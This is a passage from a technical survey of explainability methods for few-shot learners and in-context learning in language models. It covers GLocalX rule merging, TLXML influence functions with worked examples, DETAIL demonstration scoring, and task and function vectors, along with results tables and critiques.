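The age condition becomes "at least 40", "office clerk" stays, and the amount is dropped, so the joined rule is "age at least 40, office clerk: deny". The paper's worked example instead gives "age at least 40: deny", without the job. This seems to be a slip, because the paper's definition should keep a condition that both rules share. The printed rule would deny every applicant aged 40 or over, whatever their job.

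When two rules disagree, GLocalX keeps the one with higher fidelity, meaning the one that agrees with the model more often, and removes the overlapping ranges from the other. Suppose the better rule is "deny if age is at least 25 and amount is at least 10,000" and the other is "accept if age is at least 20 and amount is above 8,000". The second becomes "accept if age is 20 to 25 and amount is 8,000 to 10,000". This removes more than the overlap, because GLocalX trims each feature separately. For example, the second rule used to cover a 40-year-old who asks for 9,000, but now neither rule does. GLocalX gives such uncovered records the most common answer.

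After each trial merge, GLocalX calculates the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fidelity and penalises complexity, here measured by the average number of conditions per rule. It keeps the merge if the score is at least as good as before, and otherwise tries the next most similar pair. It stops when no merge passes this test or only one set remains. Finally, it keeps only the rules with the highest fidelity, and the user chooses how many. If several of the remaining rules cover a record, GLocalX applies the most accurate one.

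Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on data about income, credit, tax fraud and the risk that defendants will reoffend. The models were neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, although the researchers used only random forests for the credit and tax data. In their main example, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules for the reoffending data to six, which gave the same answer as the random forest for 86% of new defendants.

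But the forest itself was right in only 54.8% of cases on a question with two possible answers, so the six rules closely imitate a model that had learned very little. Three of the rules are special cases of others. For example, one rule predicts that anyone with less than 8 units of past prison time will reoffend, and two more predict the same for subsets of that group. The three narrower rules cover nobody new, so they matter only when rules conflict.

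The labels may also be reversed. One rule predicts that a man under 45 with at least four earlier offences will not reoffend. Yet according to Setzu and colleagues, the people covered by the "will reoffend" rules had 9.9 earlier offences on average, and those covered by the other rules had 2.8. A reader can notice such inconsistencies because there are only six rules, but it would be much harder with 1,515.

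A short list of rules can still leave out something important. None of the six rules mentions race, but African Americans make up 70% of the defendants covered by the "will reoffend" rules and 50% of those covered by the others. Setzu and colleagues, who found this by looking at the defendants covered, see it as a sign of possible bias.

Fidelity was highest when GLocalX kept roughly the best 5% of the rules and lower when it kept the best quarter. Setzu and colleagues attribute this to GLocalX checking merges on batches of 128 records, so a rule that happens to fit one batch can get into the final list.

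*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) also produces global rules for tabular data, but it needs only the features that mattered for each input, so it can work with many different explainers. It looks for combinations of features that matter together in many explanations, where adding any other feature would exclude some of those explanations. For example, if age and income both matter in 40 of 100 explanations, and no third feature matters in all 40, then age and income are such a combination. Müller and colleagues found suitable rules for nearly all of the 700 models they tried, on 14 datasets. Testing many models is useful because models of similar accuracy can rely on different features, so success with one might not carry over to the next.

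### What a rule for a few-shot learner would have to contain

GLocalX needs rules over features that all inputs share, while SINEX returns heatmaps over segments. Describing the photographs in words would partly solve this. Suppose the local rules for pairs of birds then take the form "query has a red breast, support photograph has a red breast: match", with similar rules for yellow, brown and other colours. No pair satisfies two of these rules, so their similarity is zero and GLocalX never merges them. With ten colours, none of them purple, it ends up with ten rules and no prediction for a purple bird, which is a serious gap for a few-shot learner.

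Forcing GLocalX to join the rules would be worse. The red and yellow rules would become "if the query is red or yellow and the support photograph is red or yellow, they match", which also covers a red bird paired with a yellow one. Each condition concerns a single feature, and a list of such conditions cannot require two features to be equal.

The remedy is to include the comparison as a feature, such as "same breast colour" with the values yes and no. Two local rules might then be "if the breast colour and bill shape are the same, the birds match" and "if the breast colour is the same and the size is similar, the birds match". Combining them gives "if the breast colour is the same, the birds match", which also covers purple birds. This rule is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that the bird network follows it.

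Whether GLocalX should accept the joined rule depends on the pairs it adds. Suppose the two local rules together cover 30 pairs and agree with the network on 27 of them, a fidelity of 90%. The joined rule covers 10 more pairs, in which the birds share a colour but differ in bill and size. If it agrees with the network on only 2 of these, fidelity falls to 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, but the average rule has one condition instead of two. GLocalX would have to use the information criterion to weigh the loss of fidelity against the simpler rule.

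Even a perfect set of such rules would not predict the answer to a 5-way task. In the invented example, the rules might label both the grosbeak, which scored 0.81, and the tanager, which scored 0.64, as matches. To choose between them, the rules would have to predict scores or compare support photographs with each other, as in "closer to the query in colour than any other support photograph".

Someone also has to list the features that the rules can use. If the network relies on the sharpness of the background and the list leaves this out, no rule can include it. The rules' predictions would then often differ from the network's, and the analyst could at least tell from the low fidelity that something was missing, which an averaged heatmap would not show.

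Fedele's 2023 outline proposed a method of this kind, a "local-to-global abstraction" of what a Siamese network has learned, inspired by GLocalX. Fedele and colleagues repeated the plan in 2024. They were well placed to carry it out, because Guidotti and Pedreschi co-authored both SINEX and GLocalX.

The announced method does not seem to have been published. The abstract of Fedele's 2026 thesis names five methods, none of which merges local explanations. Two are the explainers SINEX and RENEX, and the other three are models designed to be readable from the start, including decision trees that learn a distance. No title in his publication list on the University of Pisa's page *FEDELE, ANDREA Statistiche* suggests the method either, although the list is incomplete. An abstract can leave out a preliminary attempt, so an unpublished version may exist. The other combining methods do not take its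 place, since they were tested on ordinary classifiers rather than few-shot learners.

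## Tracing behaviour to the training tasks

The combining methods all start from explanations of what the model did with an input. TLXML (Task-Level eXplanation of Meta-Learning), a method from Mitsuka and colleagues, instead describes a few-shot learner by the training tasks that influenced it. SINEX might mark the red breast of a grosbeak, while TLXML would list the training tasks that most helped or hurt the learner on the grosbeak task. TLXML suits learners that train on whole tasks, such as MAML and Prototypical Networks. A Siamese network that trains on pairs has no training tasks to rank, though an analyst could rank the pairs in a similar way.

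### Influence functions

The obvious way to measure a training task's contribution is to delete it, train again and compare the results. Doing this for each of the 8,192 training tasks in the larger TLXML experiments would take 8,192 more training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Hampel introduced them into statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017.

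Let θ be the shared parameters, which minimise the average loss over M training tasks. Now let task j count slightly more than the others, with a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1. At the new minimum, the slope of the weighted loss must again be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

dθ/dε = −(1/M) H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ(θ),

where ∇Lⱼ is the slope of task j's loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The slope gives the direction in which task j pulls the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the pull into a distance, because the same pull moves a parameter further where the loss curves gently than where it curves steeply.

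Suppose a learner has one shared parameter, w, and two training tasks with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Training settles at w = 2. The slope of the second loss there is −2, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2, so the influence of the second task is −(1/2) × (1/2) × (−2) = 0.5. Deleting the task corresponds to ε = −1, so the formula predicts w = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Retraining on the first task alone gives w = 1, so the predicted change is only half the actual change.

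The exact minimum for a given ε is the curve (4 + 3ε)/(2 + ε), and the formula follows its tangent at ε = 0. The error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If all M tasks have equally curved losses, the formula predicts (M − k)/M of the true shift from deleting k of them. The error is negligible for one task in 8,192, but for a quarter of the tasks the formula would miss a quarter of the shift. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of deletions in practice, especially when a model has about as many parameters as training samples, or more.

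### From the shared parameters to a new task

A few-shot learner adapts to each new task, so TLXML follows the effect of a training task through the adaptation. For training task j and new task i, it computes three influences:

I_shared(j) = −(1/M) H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ(θ)

I_adapted(i, j) = (dθ′ᵢ/dθ) I_shared(j)

I_loss(i, j) = ∇Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) · I_adapted(i, j)

Here θ′ᵢ denotes the weights after adaptation to task i, and Lᵢ the loss on that task's queries. A Prototypical Network keeps its weights fixed and represents the new task by its prototypes.

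In the example, let w be the starting value that MAML adapts, and suppose a new task has the support loss (w − 4)². With a step size of 0.1, adaptation moves w from 2 to 2.4. Raising the starting value would raise the adapted value by 0.8 times as much, so the second training task has an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on the adapted weight. If the query loss is (w − 5)², its slope at 2.4 is −5.2, and the task's influence on the loss is −5.2 × 0.4 = −2.08. Because this is negative, giving the training task more weight would lower the loss, so the task helps with the new one.

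It harms a different new task, whose support loss is 2w² and whose query loss is w². The adapted value is now 1.2, the influence on that value is 0.3, and the influence on the query loss is +0.72.

The influence on the shared parameter is 0.5 in both cases because its formula does not include the new task. The other two influences changed with the new task. TLXML therefore has both a general part and a local part. The general part is hard to read, because a network with 20,000 shared parameters has 20,000 numbers per training task. A person can read a ranking of training tasks by their effect on the loss, but this ranking, like a heatmap, applies to only one new task.

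Averaging a training task's influence over many new tasks can mislead in the same way as averaging heatmaps. In the example, the second training task has a mean influence of −0.68 over the two new tasks, so it looks helpful, although it makes performance on one of them worse.

The loss also requires the correct labels for the queries, which a user doesn't have. For an unlabelled photograph, the analyst could trace the probability of "grosbeak" instead, since the same chain of derivatives works for any smooth function of the weights. She can also rank groups of training tasks, because their influences on the shared parameters add up. If a developer trained on rotated and mirrored copies of each task, the analyst can give each set of copies its own combined score.

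Mitsuka and colleagues point out that a device that stores I_shared can produce the other two influences without the training data, which they see as an advantage where storage is limited. This avoids giving users the training data, but it may not save space. In one of their experiments, with 8,192 training tasks and a network of 6,469 parameters, storing all the influences in full would take 53 million numbers, or about 210 megabytes. The 21,600 tiny photographs from which they drew the tasks take up about 66 megabytes uncompressed.

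### Cost and flat directions

With q shared parameters, the Hessian has q² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of q³ operations. In training across tasks, the loss depends on the shared parameters through the adapted weights, so the Hessian also includes the second derivatives of every adapted weight with respect to every pair of shared parameters. With p adapted weights, there are pq² of these derivatives, or about nine trillion for a MAML network with 21,029 parameters.

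The Gauss–Newton approximation leaves these second derivatives out. It is easiest to see with a squared error, ½(y − t)², where the output y depends on w and t is the target. The second derivative with respect to w is

(y′)² + (y − t) y″.

The approximation keeps the first term, which needs only first derivatives. If y = w² and t = 4, the two terms at w = 2.1 are 17.64 and 0.82, so dropping the second changes the curvature by about 4%. At w = 1 they are 4 and −6, so the approximation has the wrong sign. It therefore works best in a well-trained model, whose outputs are close to the targets.

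Mitsuka and colleagues use the equivalent for classification, which reduces the computation from the order of pq² to pq. On artificial tasks, with a network of 4,803 parameters, the exact calculation of I_shared took 2.8 hours and the approximation took 90 seconds. With about 10,000 parameters, the exact calculation ran out of memory. In the seven networks small enough for both methods, the exact and approximate scores correlated at between 0.65 and 0.81, so the approximation preserves the general tendency but can easily change which task ranks first.

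The largest network in these experiments had 28,896 parameters. *Explaining undesirable model behavior* reports that related shortcuts extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. Size alone therefore need not rule the method out.

A separate problem is that the Hessian often has no inverse. Suppose a learner describes each bird by its colour and bill shape, multiplies the two by the weights a and b, and adds the results. If every red bird in the training tasks also has a thick bill, the losses depend only on a + b, say (a + b − 1)² and (a + b − 3)². This is the earlier example with w = a + b. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits equally well, so the training tasks don't determine the difference between a and b, and the loss is flat in that direction.

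TLXML replaces the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which counts movement as zero in directions where the loss is flat. In the example, the second task then has an influence of 0.25 on each of a and b, which adds up to the earlier 0.5. In reality, a and b also depend on where training started and which algorithm it used, but Mitsuka and colleagues leave that dependence aside.

In real networks, training may stop at a point that is not a minimum. A MAML network with 1,285 parameters still had 92 directions in which the loss curved downwards, and the pseudo-inverse had to leave these out as well.

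### Tests on MAML and Prototypical Networks

The simplest check of a ranking is to test the learner on one of its own training tasks, which should rank first. Mitsuka and colleagues did this with the 1,285-parameter network after overfitting it to 128 miniImageNet tasks. With the ordinary inverse, the identical task ranked 12.6 places below the top on average. With the 92 directions removed, it ranked first in all 128 tests, and it still did when they kept only 64 directions. On Omniglot, the ordinary inverse put the identical task 66 places below the top, no better than a random order, and the best setting reduced this to 0.8. In the larger experiments, they used this check to choose how many directions to keep, so it is not independent evidence for those results.

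A harder experiment replaced the images in one out of eight training tasks with random pixels, then computed the influence of each training task on 128 ordinary test tasks. A test task counts as correct if the real training tasks score as more helpful, on average, than the noise tasks. A random order would get 64 right. The table shows the number of correct test tasks, averaged over five training runs.

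| Training tasks | MAML, miniImageNet | MAML, Omniglot | Prototypical Network, miniImageNet | Prototypical Network, Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16.4 | 68.6 | 63.0 | 77.4 |
| 256 | 14.4 | 77.0 | 108.2 | 61.0 |
| 512 | 51.2 | 118.4 | 94.4 | 112.6 |
| 1,024 | 99.6 | 114.8 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| 2,048 | 73.4 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| 4,096 | 89.2 | 82.2 | 96.4 | 84.0 |
| 8,192 | 85.6 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 81.2 |

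With 128 or 256 miniImageNet tasks, MAML's order was reversed, and noise ranked as more helpful than real photographs in almost nine tests out of ten. These networks had memorised their training tasks, which they classified perfectly, but they got only about 32% of the test queries right, when guessing would give 20%. Mitsuka and colleagues suggest that in an overfitted network only the few training tasks that resemble the test task help, and most of the others do harm. If so, the ranking is accurate and the network learned badly, but the experiment cannot rule out that the ranking itself is wrong.

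With 8,192 tasks, the average results are above chance in every column. For MAML on miniImageNet, however, noise still ranked higher in a third of the tests, so a user who asked about one task would often get a strange answer. The reported significance of 3.8 standard deviations may also be too high, because it treats the 128 tests as independent although they all use the same trained network. The number of correct tests varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 11.1, about twice what independent tests would produce.

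Mitsuka and colleagues also ran an experiment based on similarity between classes instead of noise. They built a dataset called FC60 from 60 classes of small photographs in 12 groups. A learner might train on flatfish and rays, for example, and be tested on sharks and trout. They counted how often the training tasks that shared at least two groups with a test task scored as more helpful than the rest. This happened in 676 of 1,024 test tasks for MAML and 672 for Prototypical Networks, compared with 512 expected by chance.

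The comparison method was Task2Vec, which fine-tunes a network on each task and compares tasks by how sensitive the fine-tuned network is to its different weights. It got 574 right with eight steps of fine-tuning and 657 with 64 steps. The 64-step version took 155 seconds, while TLXML took 33 seconds for MAML and 56 for Prototypical Networks. These times exclude both methods' preparatory work on the training tasks.

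All of these checks depend on the assumption that helpful training tasks resemble the new one. This is reasonable on average, but a training task on textures might help more with bird recognition than another task on birds. A method that does better on the checks also isn't necessarily more accurate. On artificial tasks with some noise mixed in, the Gauss–Newton approximation got 124 of 128 tests right and the exact formula got 113, even though the approximation is supposed to reproduce the exact scores.

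### Comparing predictions with retraining

Deleting training tasks and retraining the model is a more direct check. Mitsuka and colleagues scored the 8,192 FC60 training tasks by their average effect on 1,024 test tasks, deleted the 2,048 with the worst scores and retrained MAML from scratch. Accuracy was about 66.7%, compared with 66.3% before, a difference well within the variation between runs.

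They also tried to get the benefit without retraining, by moving the trained parameters in the direction that the influences indicate:

θ_new = θ + ξ Σⱼ I_shared(j),

where the sum runs over the selected training tasks. Setting ξ to −1 simulates deleting them. This gave 66.9%, close to the result of real deletion, but both are so near the original 66.3% that the agreement proves little. Larger steps worked better up to a point. Accuracy reached 67.4% at ξ = −4 and fell to 65.9% at ξ = −8. Strengthening the 2,048 best tasks instead raised it to 68.0% at ξ = 2, but at ξ = 8 it collapsed to 59.5%, presumably because the straight-line approximation had broken down.

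Deletion may have failed to help partly because influence functions describe the loss only around the point where training ended. A task with a bad score at the end may have been useful earlier. Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that a training example's influence can rise, fall and change sign as a model learns. They confirmed this in a toy model and found such changes in language models.

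In *Evaluating Data Influence in Meta Learning*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method for finding harmful training data, which also follows a training task's effect through the adapted weights. Their formula adds a small constant δ, which comes from a penalty on large parameters, to the curvature in every direction. This ensures that the matrix has an inverse as long as no direction curves too far downwards. Mitsuka and colleagues write that the 2025 preprint of this work replaced the Hessian with a diagonal matrix built from the sizes of the loss gradients. They consider this useful for finding harmful tasks for MAML but say that it lacks a theoretical justification. In the conference presentation, Ren, Xie and colleagues name two other shortcuts, a factorised approximation for the adaptation step and a truncated series for the inverse of H.

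Ren and colleagues also score single examples within a task. A query example affects the shared parameters directly, because training measures the error on it. A support example affects them only through the weights adapted to its task. Ren and colleagues therefore compute how the support example changes those weights, and then how that change affects the shared parameters. A developer could use these scores to find one mislabelled grosbeak in an otherwise sound task. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* likewise traces the relatedness of tasks to individual examples, in models that learn several tasks at once.

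Their comparison with retraining is more informative. On Omniglot, they removed harmful tasks by four methods and measured the resulting accuracy. Retraining reached 79.1% in 317 seconds. TracIn, an existing method, took longer and reached 76.9%. Their influence function reached 78.0% in 66 seconds, and a version of it called Direct-IF took 7 seconds but reached only 54.2%. If Direct-IF leaves out the path through the adapted weights, as its name suggests, that path matters a great deal for accuracy.

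Two models can have the same accuracy and still answer individual queries differently, so even this result does not show that the influences are right for each task. Methods that rely less on linear approximations may do better. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained flexible models to predict the effect of leaving out a task. The models' predictions correlated 25% more strongly with the true effects than those of linear models and influence functions, in experiments ranging from mathematical reasoning to reinforcement learning.

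### Are training tasks easier for users to understand?

Mitsuka and colleagues argue that local explanations often require technical expertise, whereas explanations that cite earlier tasks are closer to how people reason about their own experience. They did not test this on people. They call their evaluation "purely quantitative" and leave how non-experts would use TLXML to future work.

They cite the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues as evidence of the difficulty of local explanations. Lists of influential training examples were also ineffective in that study, so it gives little reason to expect that lists of training tasks would do better.

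The form of the explanation also raises doubts. A training task from FC60 contains 50 photographs, including the queries, so a user who looks at the top three tasks has to work out what 150 photographs have in common. Mitsuka and colleagues give the example of a test task and its top-ranked training task, which share two groups, reptiles and large man-made structures. By their count, about 58% of all the training tasks share at least two groups with a typical test task. A user who did not know this might read too much into the overlap.

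The highest-ranked training examples may not be the best ones to show. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied how to choose a few training examples to explain a language model's output. They found that common selection methods often did worse than random choice, and that balancing influence with representativeness made better use of the limited space.

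The task is also an arbitrary unit when a program assembles it at random. In FC60, each photograph would appear in about 19 of the 8,192 training tasks, so deleting one task removes hardly anything that the learner does not see elsewhere. An explanation based on training tasks would mean more if each task came from a distinct source, such as a different hospital. A doctor could then understand and check the statement "the model learned this mainly from hospitals with older scanners".

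### What a ranking cannot show

Even that statement would not show the doctor what the model uses in a scan. Similarly, a ranking of bird tasks would not show whether a network matches birds by colour or bill shape. An analyst could divide the training tasks into those in which colour separates the species and those in which only shape does, then compare each group's total influence. But, as with averaged heatmaps, she would already have to suspect that colour matters, and a task that trained the network to use colour could also have trained it to use shape.

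In the two-weight learner, one network might end up with a = 2 and b = 0, so it relies on colour alone, and another with a = 0 and b = 2, so it relies on the bill alone. Both fit the training tasks equally well. In both, the second training task has an influence of 0.25 on each weight and the first an influence of −0.25. But given a red bird with a thin bill, coded as 1 for colour and 0 for shape, the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. The two networks differ only along the flat direction, which the pseudo-inverse leaves out.

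A training task can affect the loss for this bird differently in the two networks. If the correct output is 1, the second training task raises the first network's loss and lowers the second network's loss by the same amount. An analyst who saw both rankings would know that the networks had learned different things from the same tasks. To find out that the difference was colour, she would still have to change the bird's colour and see which network's output changed.

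## Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model trains on running text, so it has no separate training tasks for TLXML to rank. Its support set, however, is visible in the prompt. For example, the whole prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" is one few-shot task, in which the two word pairs are the demonstrations and "clean" is the query. A good model continues with "dirty".

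Research on language models also uses "task" for what a group of prompts has in common, such as giving antonyms. "Mapping" is a better word for this, since each mapping covers a huge number of few-shot tasks. An explanation can account for one antonym prompt, the antonym mapping, or what the model does across many mappings.

These models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Every layer updates the hidden states, partly through attention heads, which take information from earlier tokens, weight it and add the result to the current token's hidden state. The model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token, here the arrow after "clean", and information from the demonstrations can reach that hidden state only through attention heads.

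### Which demonstrations led to an answer

*DETAIL* (2024) scores each demonstration by how much it helped or harmed the answer to a query. It uses influence functions, as TLXML does, but a prompted language model has no adapted weights to trace. *DETAIL* therefore borrows from theoretical work showing that transformers with suitable weights can carry out a regression on the demonstrations, and builds such a regression itself:

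1. Run the model on the prompt. For each demonstration, save the hidden state m(x) from a middle layer, at the last token before the label.
2. Fit weights β that predict the labels y from m(x), with a penalty λ on large weights.
3. Estimate how counting one demonstration more heavily would change β, and how that would change the error on the query.

With n demonstrations, the score is

n · g(query)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ g(demonstration), where g = m(x)ᵀ(m(x)β − y) + λβ.

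K is the sum of m(x)ᵀm(x) over the demonstrations, and I is the identity matrix. A positive score means that the demonstration helps, which is the opposite of the sign convention in TLXML.

*DETAIL* works with a fixed set of labels, so the antonym task has to be turned into classification, for example by labeling pairs of antonyms A and pairs of synonyms B. Suppose m(x) is 1 for antonyms and −1 for synonyms, label A counts as 1 and B as −1, and λ is 0. A prompt correctly labels "hot, cold" and "big, small" as A and "fast, quick" as B, but wrongly labels "up, down" as B. The regression gives β = 0.5. For the query "wet, dry", each correct demonstration scores +0.25 and the mislabeled one scores −0.75.

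Suppose the rest of the prompt swaps the letters, so that "big, small" and "up, down" are B and "fast, quick" is A, while "hot, cold" is still A. Then β becomes −0.5, the right answer for "wet, dry" is B, and "hot, cold" scores −0.75. The same line helps in one prompt and harms in the other because the letters have no meaning outside the prompt. In a real model, m(x) also depends on the demonstration's position and the text before it. Each score therefore applies only to its own prompt, and averaging scores over prompts would raise the same problems as averaging heatmaps.

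The experiments used arbitrary letters as labels, so the model had to learn the answers from the demonstrations. In one test, each prompt had 20 demonstrations. *DETAIL* added up each demonstration's scores over 20 validation queries, removed the ten lowest-scoring demonstrations and measured accuracy on 120 new queries. For comparison, LIME and Integrated Gradients scored single tokens, and each demonstration's score was the sum of its tokens' scores. The table gives the accuracy after removal, in percent.

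| Dataset | DETAIL | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 74.7 | 66.5 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 60.7 | 47.6 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 55.5 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 45.7 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 41.2 | 36.8 | 35.1 | 37.9 |

On the Subj dataset, *DETAIL* took about 5 seconds per prompt, compared with 393 for LIME and 593 for Integrated Gradients. It clearly finds better demonstrations than random selection. But when demonstrations were removed at random, accuracy on both sets of film reviews was below 50%, even though there were only two possible labels, so the model had hardly learned to classify the reviews from these prompts.

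Scores computed on Vicuna-7b, a small open model, also helped GPT-3.5, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. On Subj, GPT-3.5 reached 84.2% with the demonstrations *DETAIL* kept and 66.0% with a random selection. This transfer is useful, but it suggests that the scores partly measure the quality of the demonstrations. A wrong label harms almost any model, so finding one reveals little about how a particular model works. Like TLXML's score, *DETAIL*'s requires the right answer to the query. To find wrong labels, *DETAIL* used a variant that measures a demonstration's influence on itself and doesn't require that answer.

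### One vector for a mapping

A model might instead condense the demonstrations into something it can apply to any query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by separating the condensing step from the applying step. They ran the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the hidden state of the final arrow in a middle layer, which they called the task vector. Then they ran the model on the real query without demonstrations and replaced the arrow's hidden state with the task vector.

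Across 18 mappings and seven models, inserting the vector in place of demonstrations kept 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form in 95% of cases.

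Each of these vectors came from a single prompt. They carry some information about the mapping, because vectors from different demonstrations of the same mapping were closer to each other than to those of other mappings. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged over prompts. They began with the simplest version, the mean hidden state of the last token over many antonym prompts. Adding this mean in layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, produced the right antonym for 24.3% of queries without demonstrations.

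They got a stronger effect by using only the attention heads that matter most. To find them, they did the following:

1. For each head h, average its output at the last token over prompts that demonstrate the mapping correctly. Call the result āₕ.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, for example "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the model can no longer tell what to do.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the output of head h with āₕ, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
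4. Repeat this for every head, average the rise over many prompts and mappings, and keep the heads with the largest average.

If "dirty" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.18 with the replacement, the head's effect is +0.08 (invented numbers). GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept ten, the same ten for all mappings. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of these heads' average outputs over antonym prompts:

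v = Σₕ āₕ.

The table shows average accuracy on six mappings, including antonyms, capital cities and French translations, when the researchers added the vector about a third of the way through the model's layers.

| Model | Query only | Query and vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

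These figures count only queries the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they show how much of prompting's success the vector reproduces. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", where x is the query word, GPT-J never produced the antonym within five tokens without the vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it.

Unlike averaging heatmaps, averaging a head's output over many antonym prompts cancels much of the part that depends on the words in each prompt and leaves what the prompts share. This average can also lose information, as the average attribution of the colour-matching network did. But researchers can put the averaged vector back into the model to test whether it causes the model to give antonyms, which they can't do with an average heatmap or other combined input attributions.

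Todd and colleagues converted the vectors into words with the model's own output layer, but the words didn't describe the tasks. The antonym vector produced "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which at least suggest opposites, while the vector for French translation produced nonsense. They then built a new antonym vector to match the original's 100 most probable words. It gave the right antonym for only 4.8% of queries, compared with 48.2% for the original, so those words leave out most of what makes the vector work.

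The people who chose the prompts came up with the name "antonym vector". A reader cannot tell from the name whether the model would answer "light" with "dark" or "heavy", and someone has to run the model to find out.

### How demonstrations add up to a vector

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, connected the two scopes by looking at the function vector of one prompt. They blocked attention so that the last token could read only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then checked whether the vector of the complete prompt is a weighted sum,

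v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

with one weight for each position, fitted over a batch of prompts. The match was close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the reconstructed vector recovered most of the effect of the real one.

The weight of each demonstration depends on the others in the prompt, even though their contributions add up in a simple way. Wang and colleagues mixed clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones. For instance, "put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, whereas "go → went" rules out copying. In prompts with three clear past-tense demonstrations and seven ambiguous ones, the clear ones received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations when the demonstrations could not exchange information, and 61% when they could.

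Wang and colleagues found that the heads favoured demonstrations that made the mapping clear, whether or not they resembled the query. This also casts some doubt on the regression that *DETAIL* assumes, in which a demonstration counts for more when its hidden state resembles the query's. Both may be right, because *DETAIL* studied classification with arbitrary labels and Wang and colleagues studied simple word mappings. *DETAIL*'s scores could also be useful even if they don't describe what the model does internally.

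### Where one vector is not enough

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if its accuracy is close to that of ordinary prompting and higher than with the query alone. Many vectors meet only the second condition. Todd and colleagues tried mappings over lists of words, in which the model had to pick the last word and then transform it. They also calculated vectors for these mappings from those of simpler ones:

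v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first).

| Transformation of the last word | Ten demonstrations | Function vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capital letters | 91% | 64% | 76% |

GPT-J formed plurals almost perfectly when given demonstrations, so the vector's 28% score isn't due to a lack of ability in the model. For capital cities, the calculated vector beat even ordinary prompting. This suggests that choosing a word and transforming it are partly separate steps in the model, but the calculation helped little with plurals and the past tense.

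*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for some failures. It proposes that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the demonstrations in the prompt. In the simplest theoretical models of a transformer, the prediction for a query x is

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where η is a constant. With one blended demonstration, this becomes η ȳ (x̄ · x), which is always a multiple of ȳ. Take the mapping that swaps two coordinates, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). Two demonstrations are enough for the formula to get both right. One blended demonstration can't do it, because the two answers point in different directions.

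The rank of such a mapping is the number of independent directions in its output. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* predicts that a single vector will fail on high-rank mappings, and confirms this in practical language models.

Antonyms also differ from word to word, yet a single vector can often make the model produce them. This is probably because the model learned antonyms in training, so the vector only has to trigger a procedure that later layers carry out. Todd and colleagues' finding that the vector loses its effect when added in late layers fits this explanation. But if a prompt pairs ten names with ten arbitrary codes, the model has to get the pairs from the prompt, and one vector may not have room for them.

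A vector can also depend on the form of the question. Todd and colleagues varied the punctuation and wording around the demonstrations in 20 ways, and the vectors still gave GPT-J an average accuracy of 40.0% without demonstrations. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested larger changes, demonstrating seven mappings in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions to models with up to 72 billion parameters. Function vectors for the same mapping were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice ones.

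Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, then added antonym vectors taken from prompts in different formats. For the query "salty", the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. What researchers had called an antonym vector is better described as a vector for antonyms in a given format.

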